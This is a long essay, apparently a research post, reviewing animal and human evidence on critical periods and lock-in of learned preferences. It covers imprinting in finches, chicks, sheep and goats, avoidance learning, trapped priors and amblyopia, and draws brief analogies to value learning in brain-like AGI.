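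Food is a conventional reward, so this is some evidence against Lorenz's view that reward plays no part in imprinting. But it is only a correlation. A male already more strongly attached to his foster parents might have begged more, and begging also kept him close to them for longer.

Males that sang more to the zebra finch female in the first week showed a stronger preference for zebra finches in the later tests. Nothing they did in the second week, with the Bengalese female, predicted their preferences. Their scores with familiar females closely matched their scores with unfamiliar ones, so what they had learned applied to the whole species.

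The two-stage account does not easily explain the seven males that Immelmann moved to zebra finch aviaries on or after day 40. All seven kept a preference for Bengalese finches, though he had not let them court a Bengalese female first. If such males keep the preference about half the time, as they did in Bischof and Clayton's experiments, the chance that all seven would keep it is less than 1%.

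Some of the seven may have left the aviary before they were old enough to court. Immelmann saw first courtships between days 61 and 67, and some of the 14 males he moved spent as little as a week with zebra finches. A male that left early would have first courted in the choice test, with a Bengalese female present. Isolation could also explain part of the difference. Bischof and Clayton warn that two months alone may have exaggerated the effect of the first female, and that in a normal flock several encounters may together consolidate a preference.

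### What consolidation needs

*Sexual imprinting as a two-stage process* (Oetting, Proeve and Bischof, 1995) separated the two stages. The males also had Bengalese foster parents and spent 60 days alone, but they met each female for only an hour, the zebra finch first. Males that had received more food from their foster parents again later had different preferences from those that had received less. The zebra finch female had more influence on males that were more aroused, as measured by their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone and their displacement activities (out-of-place behaviour that animals show when their urges conflict).

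Males given access to a nestbox for 24 hours on day 99, just before the age at which the others met their first female, developed an exclusive preference for Bengalese finches. Oetting and colleagues concluded that consolidation does not depend on what the female looks like. The nestbox seems to have excited each male enough to consolidate what he had already learned, before he could learn anything from a zebra finch.

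On this evidence, the sensitive period for changing a zebra finch's sexual preference ends partly because of an event, which need not reward the preference it stabilises. Age still has some effect, since the period for consolidation can be moved only within limits, according to Bischof (2003), in *Neural mechanisms of sexual imprinting*.

Nothing in the temporal-difference rule lets one exciting episode sharply reduce later learning, so a brain-like AGI would show this effect only if its design included such a mechanism. If it did, testing a young system to find out what it valued might fix those values, as Immelmann's choice tests seem to have fixed his birds' preferences.

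### Changes in the finch's brain

Consolidation also changes the brain. According to Bischof's review, once consolidation has started, forebrain areas important for imprinting quickly adjust their density of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where a nerve cell receives connections from other cells. Huchzermeyer, Husemann and colleagues (2006), in *ZENK expression in a restricted forebrain area correlates negatively with preference*, call an "irreversible reduction of dendritic spines" in two of these areas the physiological basis of sexual imprinting.

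If a brain removes connections when it consolidates a preference, later experience has fewer connections to change. This would be a physical cause of lock-in, whatever the animal encounters afterwards. But the remaining dendritic spines can presumably still grow stronger or weaker, so a permanent loss of spines does not by itself prove that the preference is permanent.

Huchzermeyer and colleagues also measured a gene called ZENK, which becomes more active in nerve cells that have recently responded to something. In males reared by zebra finches, the two brain areas responded less to a zebra finch female than to a Bengalese female. Other males were raised by Bengalese foster parents and then spent a week with a zebra finch female at day 100. These males went on courting both species in a fixed ratio, and one of the two areas responded much more strongly to a zebra finch female than it did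 in the first group. Within this second group, males with a stronger preference for zebra finches tended to show a weaker response. A first courtship with a species other than the one that raised him can therefore leave a male with a lasting attraction to both.

### Female zebra finches

Female zebra finches also learn from their foster parents, but one meeting with a male has less effect on them. In *Sexual Imprinting in Female Zebra Finches*, Oetting and Bischof gave 31 females Bengalese finch foster parents, isolated them from day 40, and let them meet males from day 100. In the tests, each female sat between a zebra finch male and a Bengalese finch male. One-way mirrors hid her from the males so that they would not court her. The experimenters scored where she sat and which male she faced, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

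One group of females met only a Bengalese male, for an hour. Their median score was 0.29, a clear preference for Bengalese finches. It was still 0.35 after four months alone, and 0.28 after a week with a zebra finch male. The other two groups met a male of each species for an hour, three days apart. Their median scores were 0.50 when the Bengalese male came first and 0.59 when the zebra finch came first, which did not differ significantly. So, unlike males, females could still change their preference after meeting a second bird of the opposite sex.

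After four months alone, the scores of most females in these two groups moved back towards their foster parents' species. In the group that had met the zebra finch first, all nine remaining females had lower scores, with a median of 0.40. Each female then spent a week with a male of the species she had met first. Most scores rose again towards zebra finches, even in the group that spent the week with a Bengalese finch male.

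Oetting and Bischof attribute the drop to isolation, which they think temporarily changed the balance between two stored memories. Their explanation fits weak lock-in, since an early preference returned for a time without new experience of the foster species. They also conclude that consolidation is slower in females than in males, and suggest that females may need to see a nest or other signs of a male's quality before a preference settles. They could not entirely rule out that the females had become less changeable with age by the last exposure.

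### Lambs with goat mothers and kids with sheep mothers

Mammals can also acquire lasting sexual preferences from their mothers. In 1992 the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and John Skinner of the University of Pretoria began a large cross-fostering study of sheep and goats, whose mothers bond strongly with their individual young. Goats fostered 21 newborn lambs and sheep fostered 18 newborn kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998).

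Kendrick (2002) describes the design in a public lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* The fostered animals lived with their foster mothers in mixed groups, where they could always interact with adults and young of their own species. Some had a sibling of their own species and others had one of the foster species. The controls were ordinary lambs and kids living with their own mothers in the same groups.

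The young animals played and groomed more like their foster species, but their calls, climbing and browsing did not change. When they matured, Kendrick's team gave them daily choices between tethered males and females of both species. The fostered males almost always chose to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, while fostered females divided their choices about equally. The controls chose only their own species, although they had lived with both since birth. The species of a fostered animal's sibling made no difference. The preference therefore probably came from the bond with the mother, since exposure alone doesn't explain it. The animals also preferred photographs of faces from the foster species, which suggests that faces were part of what they had learned.

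The experimenters then moved the animals into flocks of their own species and tested them every year. The males' preferences were virtually unchanged after three years, according to *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), the team's fuller report. Kendrick's lecture gives the follow-up as four years. Within one to two years, the females mated only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

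Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, describe the mother's effect on females' preferences as "totally reversible" and suggest that the bond with her may fix males' preferences irreversibly. Adult testosterone does not explain this difference, because males castrated within two days of birth and then given a short course of testosterone showed the same mating preference as intact males. Kendrick thinks the most likely cause is hormones acting on the male brain before birth.

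Three or four years in a new flock is a long test, but the only treatment was the move. The males could also mate with their own species, and sometimes did, especially when they had no alternative. This is moderate lock-in, like that of Immelmann's zebra finches. Kendrick's males had already taken choice tests and mated with the foster species before they moved. If sheep and goats consolidate their preferences as zebra finches do, those tests may have helped fix the males' preferences, a problem Immelmann's study may share. The females took the same tests and their preferences still changed later, so mating in a test is not enough to fix a female's preference.

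An older experiment had a different result. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth and fed them milk replacer from artificial nipples. Fifteen lambs each lived with a kid, and the rest of the animals lived in pairs of their own species. When the animals were about eight months old, the experimenters began releasing each one into a pasture with a pen of rams at one end and a pen of male goats at the other. The lambs that had lived with kids spent as much of their time near the goats as ordinary goats did, and the kids that had lived with lambs spent as much of their time near the rams as ordinary sheep did.

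Price and Tomlinson then kept the animals with only their own species for 34 to 90 days and tested them again. Animals from the mixed pairs no longer behaved differently from the controls, which had always lived with their own species. The change was more complete in kids that had spent at least 57 days with other goats. The result for sheep is less clear because four of the nine control sheep also strongly preferred the goats in the second test. They may have done so because the goats were more active and noisy.

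All these animals were male, so sex alone can't account for the contrast with Kendrick's results. They had no mother to bond with, and a companion of the same age may leave a weaker memory than a mother does. Price and Tomlinson also measured which group of males an animal stayed near, which may change more easily than its choice of a mate. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations, which would compare animals raised with and without a foster mother on the same tests.

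There is some evidence that early preferences can last in wild birds, which have not been isolated or put through mating tests. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* includes hunters' reports of 13 hybrid male ducks shot in flocks, eleven with their mother's species and two with their father's. Since the mother raises the ducklings, this suggests that males stay attached to her species long after they leave her. Only six of the thirteen were shot in December or January, when pairing is well under way, so the count is better evidence of which species they flocked with than of which they would have mated with.

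### People who grow up together

The best-known claim about early experience and sexual choice in people is Edvard Westermarck's 1891 proposal that those who live closely together from early childhood come to feel sexual aversion rather than attraction to each other. He thought this explained why brothers and sisters rarely want to marry.

Some of the evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where children grew up in groups of the same age. Joseph Shepher studied all 65 second-generation adolescents and adults in one kibbutz and found no sexual relationships between people who had grown up in the same group. He also found no marriages within a group among 2,769 marriages of second-generation adults across all kibbutzim. Shepher called the effect "negative imprinting" in the title of his 1971 paper. The paper's summary is reproduced in *Incest Avoidance*, an entry in PsychTable,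 an online database of proposed psychological adaptations.

Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, dispute this reading of the kibbutz evidence. They found that people who had grown up in the communal system were often attracted to members of their group and only rarely felt an aversion to them. They think the group's cohesion explains the avoidance better. In a reply to critics, *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), they object that marriage records are not a sufficient measure of attraction. Each group was also all of one age, so anyone who wanted a spouse a few years older or younger had to look outside the group.

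In a "minor marriage" in Taiwan and China, a family took in a baby girl, and her future mother-in-law raised her with the boy she was to marry. Wolf's *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos* treats these marriages as a natural experiment on Westermarck's idea, because custom required sex between people who had grown up together. *Incest Avoidance*, a Boise State University textbook chapter, cites Wolf's studies of marriages in Taiwan from 1900 to 1925 as support for Westermarck.

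If Westermarck was right, minor marriages are the closest human parallel to the finches and sheep in these experiments, because years of marriage and the family's expectation of children would have worked against an aversion formed in early childhood. But an unhappy or childless marriage can have many causes, and marriage records from Taiwan, like those from the kibbutzim, can't show what either spouse felt.

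## How avoiding the unfamiliar keeps an early preference in place

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the animal would encounter next. Salzen and Meyer replaced one hanging ball with another, and Kendrick's team moved sheep and goats into new flocks. An animal that can go where it likes may avoid anything unfamiliar, so its first preference can last even if its ability to learn has not declined. Ethologists came across this possibility while debating when a chick or duckling becomes too old to imprint.

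### The length of the filial sensitive period

Early researchers thought the imprinting period ended within about a day. According to Hess's encyclopedia article *Imprinting*, Eric Fabricius found in 1951 that ducklings imprinted most easily at 12 hours old and hardly at all after 24. Hess put the limit for his own ducklings at about 30 hours. But according to Bolhuis, Smith and Nott's chicks, which started following as late as day ten, kept following until at least day 28.

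Much of this disagreement comes from differences in procedure. In the 1950s Jaynes, in *Imprinting*, put chicks of different ages into an alley for half an hour with a green cardboard cube that moved and paused. He counted a chick as imprinted if it spent at least 60 of the last 300 seconds within a foot of the cube. He found that 83% of the chicks between one and six hours old passed, but none passed if they first saw the cube at 54 hours old or later.

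Ten days after this first session, Jaynes put the chicks back in the alley. Of the 17 that had seen the cube on their second or third day without following it, nine now followed it. None of 14 other chicks followed the cube when they first saw it at this age, so the nine had learned something about it in the first session, when they seemed too old to learn. Jaynes called this latent imprinting. He also left a few chicks aged five and six days in the alley for several hours instead of half an hour. Most followed the cube, though they had never seen it before, and he suggested that longer sessions might stretch the period to a week or more.

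A bird's visual experience before the test also affects its response. Moltz and Stettner (1961) fitted ducklings with hoods that let in only diffuse light, so the birds could see brightness but no shapes. Ducklings raised in ordinary light responded most to a moving object at 12 hours of age and very little at 48. The hooded ducklings responded most at 24 hours and still responded strongly at 48, so reaching two days of age had not made them unable to imprint.

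### A period that ends itself

Bateson's view that experience ends the imprinting period goes back at least to Sluckin and Salzen, who proposed in 1961 that an attached bird avoids strange things and so never spends long enough with them to form a second attachment. Salzen later proposed that the bird builds a neural model of the familiar object, approaches whatever matches the model and avoids whatever doesn't.

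This explains the hooded ducklings, which had seen nothing they could attach to. It also explains why chicks that live together imprint less readily on an experimenter's object, since they have already imprinted on each other. Even a chick alone in a cage can become attached to features of the cage. This makes the theory hard to test, because an experimenter who wants to know whether a week-old bird can still imprint has to make sure that it hasn't already imprinted on its cage.

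If older birds fail to imprint on a strange object because they avoid it, keeping them near it should allow them to imprint. Bolhuis cites a study of ducklings by Hoffman, Ratner and Eiserer (1972), *Role of visual imprinting in the emergence of specific filial attachments*, as showing that forced exposure can overcome the fear of a new object, and that the birds can then imprint on it. Bolhuis takes this to refute any strict sensitive period.

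Salzen and Meyer's experiment also used forced exposure, because the chicks couldn't leave the cage where the second ball hung. McCabe points out that chicks in such reversal experiments can attach to an object they at first avoid. He concludes that the brain's capacity for imprinting may outlast the period in which the bird's behaviour shows it.

Howard Hoffman's explanation differs slightly from Sluckin and Salzen's. He thought that fear of novelty develops with age, at about day three in ducklings, whether or not the bird has imprinted on anything. *Imprinting*, a short summary of his research, defines the critical period as the time before this fear begins. After that, a familiar object still comforts the duckling, but a strange one frightens the bird until enough exposure makes the object familiar.

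The two explanations predict different behaviour from a bird that has never seen anything. If attachment causes the avoidance, the bird should still be ready to imprint. If age causes it, the bird should fear the first object it meets. *Translational control of auditory imprinting and structural plasticity by eIF2α* reports a similar experiment. Chicks spent their first days in the dark, then trained in a running wheel in front of a screen and a loudspeaker. One-day-old chicks imprinted on both the images and the sounds, but four-day-old chicks imprinted on neither. The older chicks had seen nothing to attach to, so a period that ends only because a bird has imprinted can't explain their failure. Hoffman's version can, and so can a change in the brain. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* (Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues, 2021) describes a hormone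 that helps to time the period.

Jaynes doubted that fear ended the critical period. Some of his chicks ran from the cube on the third day and imprinted on it anyway, while others showed no fear and didn't imprint. None of the 14 chicks that first saw the cube at 12 or 13 days old followed it, though only three showed any fear, and it passed quickly. These chicks had lived together in pens, so they may already have been attached to each other. In that case, something closer to Bateson's competitive exclusion, rather than fear, could have kept them from following the cube.

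Species may also differ. A secondhand summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reports that, in a 1980 experiment, ducks could still imprint later in life but chickens could not.

On balance, avoidance explains only part of why the critical period ends. It is enough to explain why some birds past the usual age seem unable to change their preference but do change it when an experimenter keeps them near something new. It doesn't explain the results from the four-day-old chicks kept in the dark, unless those chicks were afraid of everything.

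### Learned fear and its return

Young birds avoid strange objects that have never hurt them. Animals also learn to avoid things that have hurt them, and can keep avoiding them long after the danger has gone. Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the outcome that taught it stops happening. It requires the animal to find out that the outcome has stopped.

In the early 1950s the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to avoid a severe electric shock by jumping over a barrier when a signal came on. When the experimenters switched off the shock, the dogs kept jumping, some for hundreds of trials. A dog that jumps every time never learns that staying is now safe. Under the temporal-difference rule, its estimate of the value of staying is very low and is updated only when the dog stays.

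Solomon and his colleagues also tried blocking the jump with a sheet of glass, so the dogs had to stay and experience the signal without a shock. This stopped the jumping in only some of the dogs, so that amount of forced exposure doesn't always end avoidance learned from a severe shock.

Extinguished responses can also come back. Pavlov found that a dog that had stopped salivating at a signal would salivate at it again after a rest, without further training. In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles showed that place matters too. Their rats learned to fear a signal in one chamber and lost the fear in a second chamber, where the signal came without shocks. When the rats went back to the first chamber, the fear returned. The usual interpretation is that extinction mostly adds a new memory instead of erasing the old one, much as a chick can keep a memory of its first ball while it prefers the second.

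A learner that stored one number for each situation would not do this, because the temporal-difference rule overwrites the number. But a large network estimates value from many features, including features of the place. If designers changed the reward and then retrained such a network in only one kind of environment, it could learn that an old goal no longer brings reward there. Its old estimate might still determine what it did elsewhere.

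### Trapped priors

Avoidance preserves a belief by keeping new evidence away. A belief could also persist because it changes how new evidence feels, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*. A prior is what someone expects before they get new evidence, and Alexander calls it trapped when a strong early event colours later experience so much that the person can no longer update away from the prior.

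One of Alexander's examples is a distant cousin who, as a small child, bit into a cherry tomato that burst in his mouth. The cousin is now in his thirties and still won't eat tomatoes. Alexander also mentions people whose sexual interests seem to date from one early experience and persist despite many later experiences of a different kind.

Alexander connects this to the way engineers lower the learning rate as they train an AI system. If children's brains do something similar, one bad event could change a child's preferences a lot, and the adult could no longer make an update large enough to undo it. He treats "learning rate" and "temperature" as the same thing, but in reinforcement learning temperature is a separate setting that controls how randomly a learner chooses among its options. A child with a high temperature would be more likely to try tomatoes again, and so to escape the trap.

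Alexander doesn't put the idea into equations. One simple version starts from the temporal-difference rule for a situation with nothing after it. Suppose the learner doesn't experience the reward r as it is, but as a blend of r and what it expected:

experienced reward = wV + (1 − w)r

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the experience that comes from expectation. Putting this blend into the rule in place of r gives:

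V ← V + α(1 − w)(r − V)

So the expectation multiplies the learning rate by 1 − w. With α at 0.1 and w at 0, the gap between V and r halves in about seven visits. If expectation makes up 90% of the experience, halving takes about 69 visits. The prior is completely trapped only when w is 1 and the person experiences only what they expected. But a nearly trapped prior could still last a lifetime if the person rarely tests it, or if the learning rate falls before they have made enough visits.

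The evidence for trapped priors in Alexander's post is anecdotal. As a child he once thought he would drown at a beach, which sounds worse than a burst tomato, but he now likes beaches as much as anyone. He has no explanation for why the tomato had a lasting effect and the beach didn't, and calls such events "still pretty mysterious".

The tomato story is also compatible with both a trapped prior and ordinary avoidance. If the cousin has avoided tomatoes since childhood, he has had no chance to find out that he might like them. Having him eat them regularly would test this. His dislike should fade if avoidance were the whole cause, but if his prior were trapped, each tomato would taste as bad as he expected. In a similar test, Hoffman's ducklings came to accept strange objects. Some of Solomon's dogs did not lose their fear behind the glass, which is compatible with a trapped prior, but also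 with a belief that changes too slowly to show over a limited number of trials.

### Liked things and avoided things

Avoidance makes an animal slow to discover that something it dislikes or fears has become rewarding, because it gets no evidence of the change while it stays away. It soon finds out when something it likes stops being rewarding, because it keeps going back.

Suppose a learner always chooses the option with the highest estimated value and has a learning rate of 0.1. It values one option at 1 and another at −1, and a third is worth 0. If the designers change the reward for the first option to 0, its estimate falls below a half after seven visits, which the learner makes without encouragement. If they change the reward for the second option to 1, its estimate stays at −1 permanently because the learner never chooses it. If the learner instead tries the disliked option at random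 once in every hundred choices, it still needs seven visits to bring the estimate above 0, which take about 700 choices.

The learner can also stop trying the first option before discovering how far its value has fallen. If the third option were worth 0.5, the learner would switch to it once its estimate of the first fell below that, at about 0.48, and would never learn that the first was now worth nothing. If the third option then disappeared, the learner would go back to the first. To an observer, this would look like weak lock-in, but the learner would only be acting on an out-of-date estimate.

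Experiments on ducklings give some support for the part of this asymmetry that concerns liked objects. *Modification of ducklings' filial behavior by aversive stimulation* describes experiments in which ducklings received electric shocks either when the object they had imprinted on was present or when it was absent. Shocks in its presence reversed their usual preference for it over new objects. The birds stayed near the object because they liked it, so they could learn to associate it with pain.

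The effect of pain on following may depend on age. Kovach and Hess found in 1963 that painful shocks made young birds follow an object more during the usual imprinting age, but less after that age. Fabricius's newly hatched ducklings likewise kept following older ducklings that nipped and harassed them.

Two other experiments show that visiting a liked thing isn't always enough to change the preference. In *Persistence of acquired behavioral control in the context of imprinting* (1975), a moving object stopped ducklings' distress calls at once. After eight 20-minute sessions with it, the object could calm them even when it was still. The ducklings then had thirty more sessions over ten days in which they never saw it move, and it still calmed them throughout. If the still object had calmed them only because it predicted movement, thirty sessions should have given them plenty of opportunity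 to learn that the movement had stopped. Perhaps the sight of the object had become comforting in itself, so the lack of movement didn't matter to them.

Hess found something similar with food. He rewarded chicks with food for pecking at particular stimuli, then stopped the rewards. Chicks trained on their third day kept pecking at the same stimuli for at least ten days, with no sign of slowing down. Training on day one or after day five had no such effect. This is closer to a reward-trained value that resists a change in reward than anything in the imprinting experiments, because the chicks kept pecking after the rewards stopped. But ten days is a short test, and Hess considered this a special kind of learning, different from the ordinary kind in which pecking soon stops once the food does.

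Avoidance may weaken on its own. Jaynes's chicks were much less afraid of the cube in their second week than on their third day. Chicks also sometimes seek out new things, and *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* cites experiments in which they preferred novel patterns after three days of imprinting. An animal with some curiosity will occasionally try what it would otherwise avoid.

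An artificial learner could get stuck with an early preference in the same way, without any biological machinery, if it chooses by its current estimates and learns mainly from what it chooses. Planning with a model helps only if the model includes the changed reward. Designers can also start training episodes in situations the system would otherwise avoid, as Salzen and Meyer did with the second ball. But they have to know which situations those are, and a record of the system's usual behavior would not include them.

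## How the brain closes critical periods and how they have been reopened

A change in the brain could explain why the four-day-old chicks kept in the dark failed to imprint. Neuroscientists understand such changes best in the visual cortex, the area of the mammalian brain that receives signals from the eyes. They know several of the cells and molecules that end its critical period, and they have reopened it in adult rats and mice.

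The vision experiments show one physical form that lock-in can take and how much of it a later treatment can undo. They are an imperfect model for preferences, because reward doesn't train a kitten's cortex to favour one eye and the kitten doesn't come to like that eye more.

### Closing one eye

Most cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes, though often more strongly to one, a bias called ocular dominance. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began sewing one eye of a kitten shut, reopening it weeks or months later, and recording from cells in the cortex. A normal eye could activate about 85% of the cells, but an eye kept shut for the first three months of life could activate only about 7%.

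In 1970 Hubel and Wiesel reported that near the start of the fourth week of life, kittens suddenly became susceptible to the effects of closing one eye. They stayed highly susceptible until some time between the sixth and eighth weeks, and lost the susceptibility around the end of the third month. In the fourth and fifth weeks, closing the eye for three or four days had a clear effect, and closing it for six days had almost as much effect as closing it for three months from birth. In an adult cat, closing one eye for more than a year had no detectable effect.

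Opening the eye again did little to reverse the damage to the cortex, even in cats that had both eyes open for up to five years after three months of closure. The cats regained some sight through the weak eye, but only if Hubel and Wiesel closed the good one, and even that did not detectably change the cortex.

In 1974 Colin Blakemore and Richard Van Sluyters opened each kitten's closed eye and closed the other one at the same time. In kittens five weeks old, the cortex switched almost entirely to the newly opened eye, but at 14 weeks the same operation changed almost nothing.

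Closing both eyes did much less damage than closing one, so the two eyes seem to compete for connections. Bateson's model of imprinting similarly assumes that a familiar object takes up capacity that a new object would need. But a chick in Salzen and Meyer's experiment could attach to a second ball once the first was gone, while a cat past its critical period showed little recovery in the cortex even when its good eye was shut. For ocular dominance in cats, the lock-in is at least moderate, and years of ordinary experience did not reverse it.

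### How inhibition starts the period

Closing an eye changes the cortex only after enough inhibition has developed there. Inhibitory cells quieten other cells by releasing a chemical called GABA. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues found that closing an eye for a few days at the usual age did not shift ocular dominance in mice that lacked one of the two enzymes that make GABA. The shift appeared when they gave the mice diazepam (Valium), which strengthens the effect of GABA.

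Michela Fagiolini and Hensch later found that diazepam could start the critical period in the mutant mice at any age, and could start it early in normal mice. Without treatment, the mutants never entered a critical period. So the period depends on how mature the inhibitory cells are, and age matters mainly because those cells normally mature on a schedule.

Transplants gave further evidence for this. In 2010 Derek Southwell and colleagues moved inhibitory cells from mouse embryos into the visual cortex of newborn mice. The mice had their normal critical period, then a second one when the transplanted cells reached the age at which the mice's own inhibitory cells had opened the first. In 2015 Melissa Davis and colleagues put embryonic inhibitory cells into adult mice, which created a new critical period and restored vision that the mice had lost through early eye closure.

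Too little inhibition prevents the critical period from starting, but a mature level seems to help keep the period closed. In adult rats, drugs that reduced inhibition in the cortex also made ocular dominance changeable again.

### What keeps the period closed

Several changes in the cortex hold ocular dominance in place after the critical period ends. One is the growth of perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar chains that form around some nerve cells, particularly one class of inhibitory cell. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected an enzyme that breaks down the sugar chains into the visual cortex of adult rats. Closing one eye then shifted ocular dominance towards the open eye, which does not normally happen at that age.

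Their 2006 experiment tested whether the same enzyme could repair old damage. The rats had one eye shut from early in life. When they were adults, the experimenters opened that eye, closed the other and injected the enzyme. Ocular dominance and the sharpness of the rats' vision recovered completely, and the density of dendritic spines returned to normal.

When a male zebra finch consolidates his preference for a mate, his forebrain loses dendritic spines, a loss that Huchzermeyer and colleagues called irreversible. The rat experiment shows that adult brain tissue can regain spines it lacked because of early experience, at least in the visual cortex and with the nets broken down. It is an open question whether an enzyme would do the same in a finch, and whether the finch would then change his preference.

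Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, is another brake. Some of its proteins limit the growth of nerve fibres, partly by acting on the Nogo receptor. In 2005 Aaron McGee and colleagues found that mice without this receptor had a critical period that was normal except that it never closed. Closing one eye in adulthood shifted their ocular dominance as it would in a young mouse.

McGee's laboratory later showed that ocular dominance plasticity does not guarantee a recovery of sight. Mice that lacked the receptor in all cells spontaneously regained sharp vision after a long eye closure. Mice that lacked it only in one class of inhibitory cell kept juvenile ocular dominance plasticity as adults, but their vision did not recover. A treatment can therefore reopen one part of a critical period without restoring the function that early experience damaged.

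A third brake is a protein called Lynx1, which dampens the response of nerve cells to acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention and arousal. In 2010 Hirofumi Morishita, Hensch and colleagues reported that Lynx1 becomes more abundant in the mouse visual cortex after the critical period. In mice that lacked it, closing one eye still shifted ocular dominance in adulthood. If these mice had one eye closed early in life, reopening it was enough to restore normal sharpness of vision. Normal adult mice also recovered from early eye closure when they received physostigmine, a drug that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine.

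The adult animals still had the capacity to change, but these three brakes held it back. A brain-like AGI would have none of them unless its designers built in an equivalent, which they could also remove. The nearest equivalent is a learning rate that falls during training.

### Amblyopia in older children and adults

Amblyopia, sometimes called lazy eye, is the human form of the condition that Hubel and Wiesel produced in kittens. It develops when a child's eyes point in different directions, or when one is out of focus or clouded, and the cortex comes to favor one eye over the other. Vision in the weaker eye stays poor even after glasses or surgery correct the original fault. The standard treatment is to patch the better eye for part of each day so that the child uses the weaker one.

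Patching for amblyopia (lazy eye) works best in young children, but it can still help some older children and teenagers. An American trial published in 2005 tested treatment in 507 patients aged 7 to 17. Among those aged 7 to 12, 53% responded to glasses combined with patching and other treatment, and 25% responded to glasses alone. Among those aged 13 to 17, the figures were 25% and 23%, so the extra treatment added almost nothing overall. But among teenagers who had never had patching or eye drops, 47% responded to the full treatment and 20% to glasses alone.

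Some adults with one weaker eye begin to see better through it, without any treatment, after losing sight in the other. Jugnoo Rahi and colleagues reported in 2002 that this happened in about a tenth of a group of British patients. The weaker eye evidently had connections that the better eye had been suppressing. This is a human example of weak lock-in in which, unusually, the option that lost early can return when its competitor disappears.

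Researchers have tried drugs that act on the same systems as the animal treatments, with mixed results. Donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, slows the breakdown of acetylcholine as physostigmine does. In a pilot study published in 2023, 16 patients aged 9 to 37 took it for 12 weeks. Vision in the weaker eye improved by an average of 1.2 lines on an eye chart, four patients gained two lines or more, and the gains lasted at least ten weeks after treatment ended. But the study had no placebo group, and the patients under 18 also wore patches. An earlier pilot study found that donepezil did not help adults with amblyopia learn more from visual training.

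In a 2008 study, fluoxetine (Prozac) restored ocular dominance plasticity in adult rats and allowed amblyopic rats to recover. In people, a randomised trial published in 2018 gave adults ten weeks of visual training with either fluoxetine or a placebo, and both groups improved by about the same amount. A smaller randomised trial in Iran, published the next year, reported a benefit. Older children who wore patches and took levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, gained an average of 5.2 letters, compared with 3.8 for those who wore patches and took a placebo, a difference too small to matter much to a patient.

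The gap between rodents and people may be partly due to the strength of the treatment. Experimenters have injected enzymes into the rat cortex, deleted genes in mice and moved embryonic cells between animals. A tablet that slightly raises the level of one chemical throughout the brain is a much weaker intervention. Rodents may also recover more easily. In 2013 Kevin Duffy and Donald Mitchell found that ten days in complete darkness allowed amblyopic kittens to regain normal vision in about a week, but adult cats later showed no such benefit.

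A newer approach acts on the eye instead of the cortex. In 2021 Duffy, Mark Bear of MIT and their colleagues injected a nerve toxin into the better eye of amblyopic cats and mice, which temporarily stopped its retina from sending signals. The weaker eye then recovered at ages when covering the better eye no longer worked. The toxin also blocks the background activity that a covered eye still sends to the brain.

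In 2025 Bear's laboratory reported that silencing the *weaker* eye also works. After two days without signals from that eye, the visual cortex of adult mice responded much more evenly to both eyes a week later. The researchers attribute this to relay cells between the eye and the cortex, which fire in synchronised bursts when their normal input stops. The result is surprising because the weaker eye improved after getting no practice. The approach has not yet been through trials in patients, and the record with drugs gives reason to wait for them.

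### Thyroid hormone and the chick's window

The chick experiments are more informative about preferences than the visual cortex studies, because an animal's attachments are not stored in the visual cortex. In experiments published in 2012, researchers in Japan found that T3, the active form of thyroid hormone, is important for imprinting. The level of T3 in the chick's brain rises in the days before hatching, peaks around hatching, and falls to a low level by about the fifth day. Imprinting training also causes more T3 to enter the brain.

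Experimenters kept chicks in the dark and trained them on a rotating yellow toy block for two one-hour sessions. Untreated chicks imprinted during the first three days after hatching but not on day four. Chicks injected with the thyroid hormone T3 half an hour before training imprinted strongly on days four and six, but the injection did not effectively restore imprinting on days eight and ten. McCabe takes this as evidence that other factors also limit the period, since extra hormone can't extend it beyond about ten days.

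The effect was fairly specific to T3. Injecting caffeine, dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline or testosterone into the IMM (the forebrain region that stores the memory of the imprinting object) did not make four-day-old chicks imprint. This counts against the idea that T3 only makes a chick more alert or active.

Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, found the same result with a toy on a video screen. Four-day-old chicks given T3 had significantly higher imprinting scores than chicks given an inactive injection. This repetition is useful but not independent, because several members of the team had also worked on the 2012 study.

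Thyroid hormone levels before hatching also affect imprinting. Serizawa, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, injected eggs with a drug that blocks thyroid hormone production on each of the last three days of incubation. Hormone levels in the embryos' blood fell but returned to normal within an hour of hatching. When training began 30 hours after hatching, these chicks approached the training object as readily as control chicks in the first session, but lost interest in the second and ended with weaker preferences for it.

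#### What the injections did not change

The chicks that needed T3 on day four had never imprinted on anything. Other chicks in the 2012 study, which had trained on one object on day one, could imprint on a second object on day four without a T3 injection. Blocking the hormone just before the second session did not stop them. They also remembered the first object afterwards.

A rise in the thyroid hormone T3 on day one, from imprinting or from an injection, leaves the chick able to imprint on a new colour several days later. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* (Saheki, Aoki and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a second, slower action of the hormone. In the 2012 experiments, chicks could imprint on day eight after a single injection on day one or day four, but not after an injection on day eight itself.

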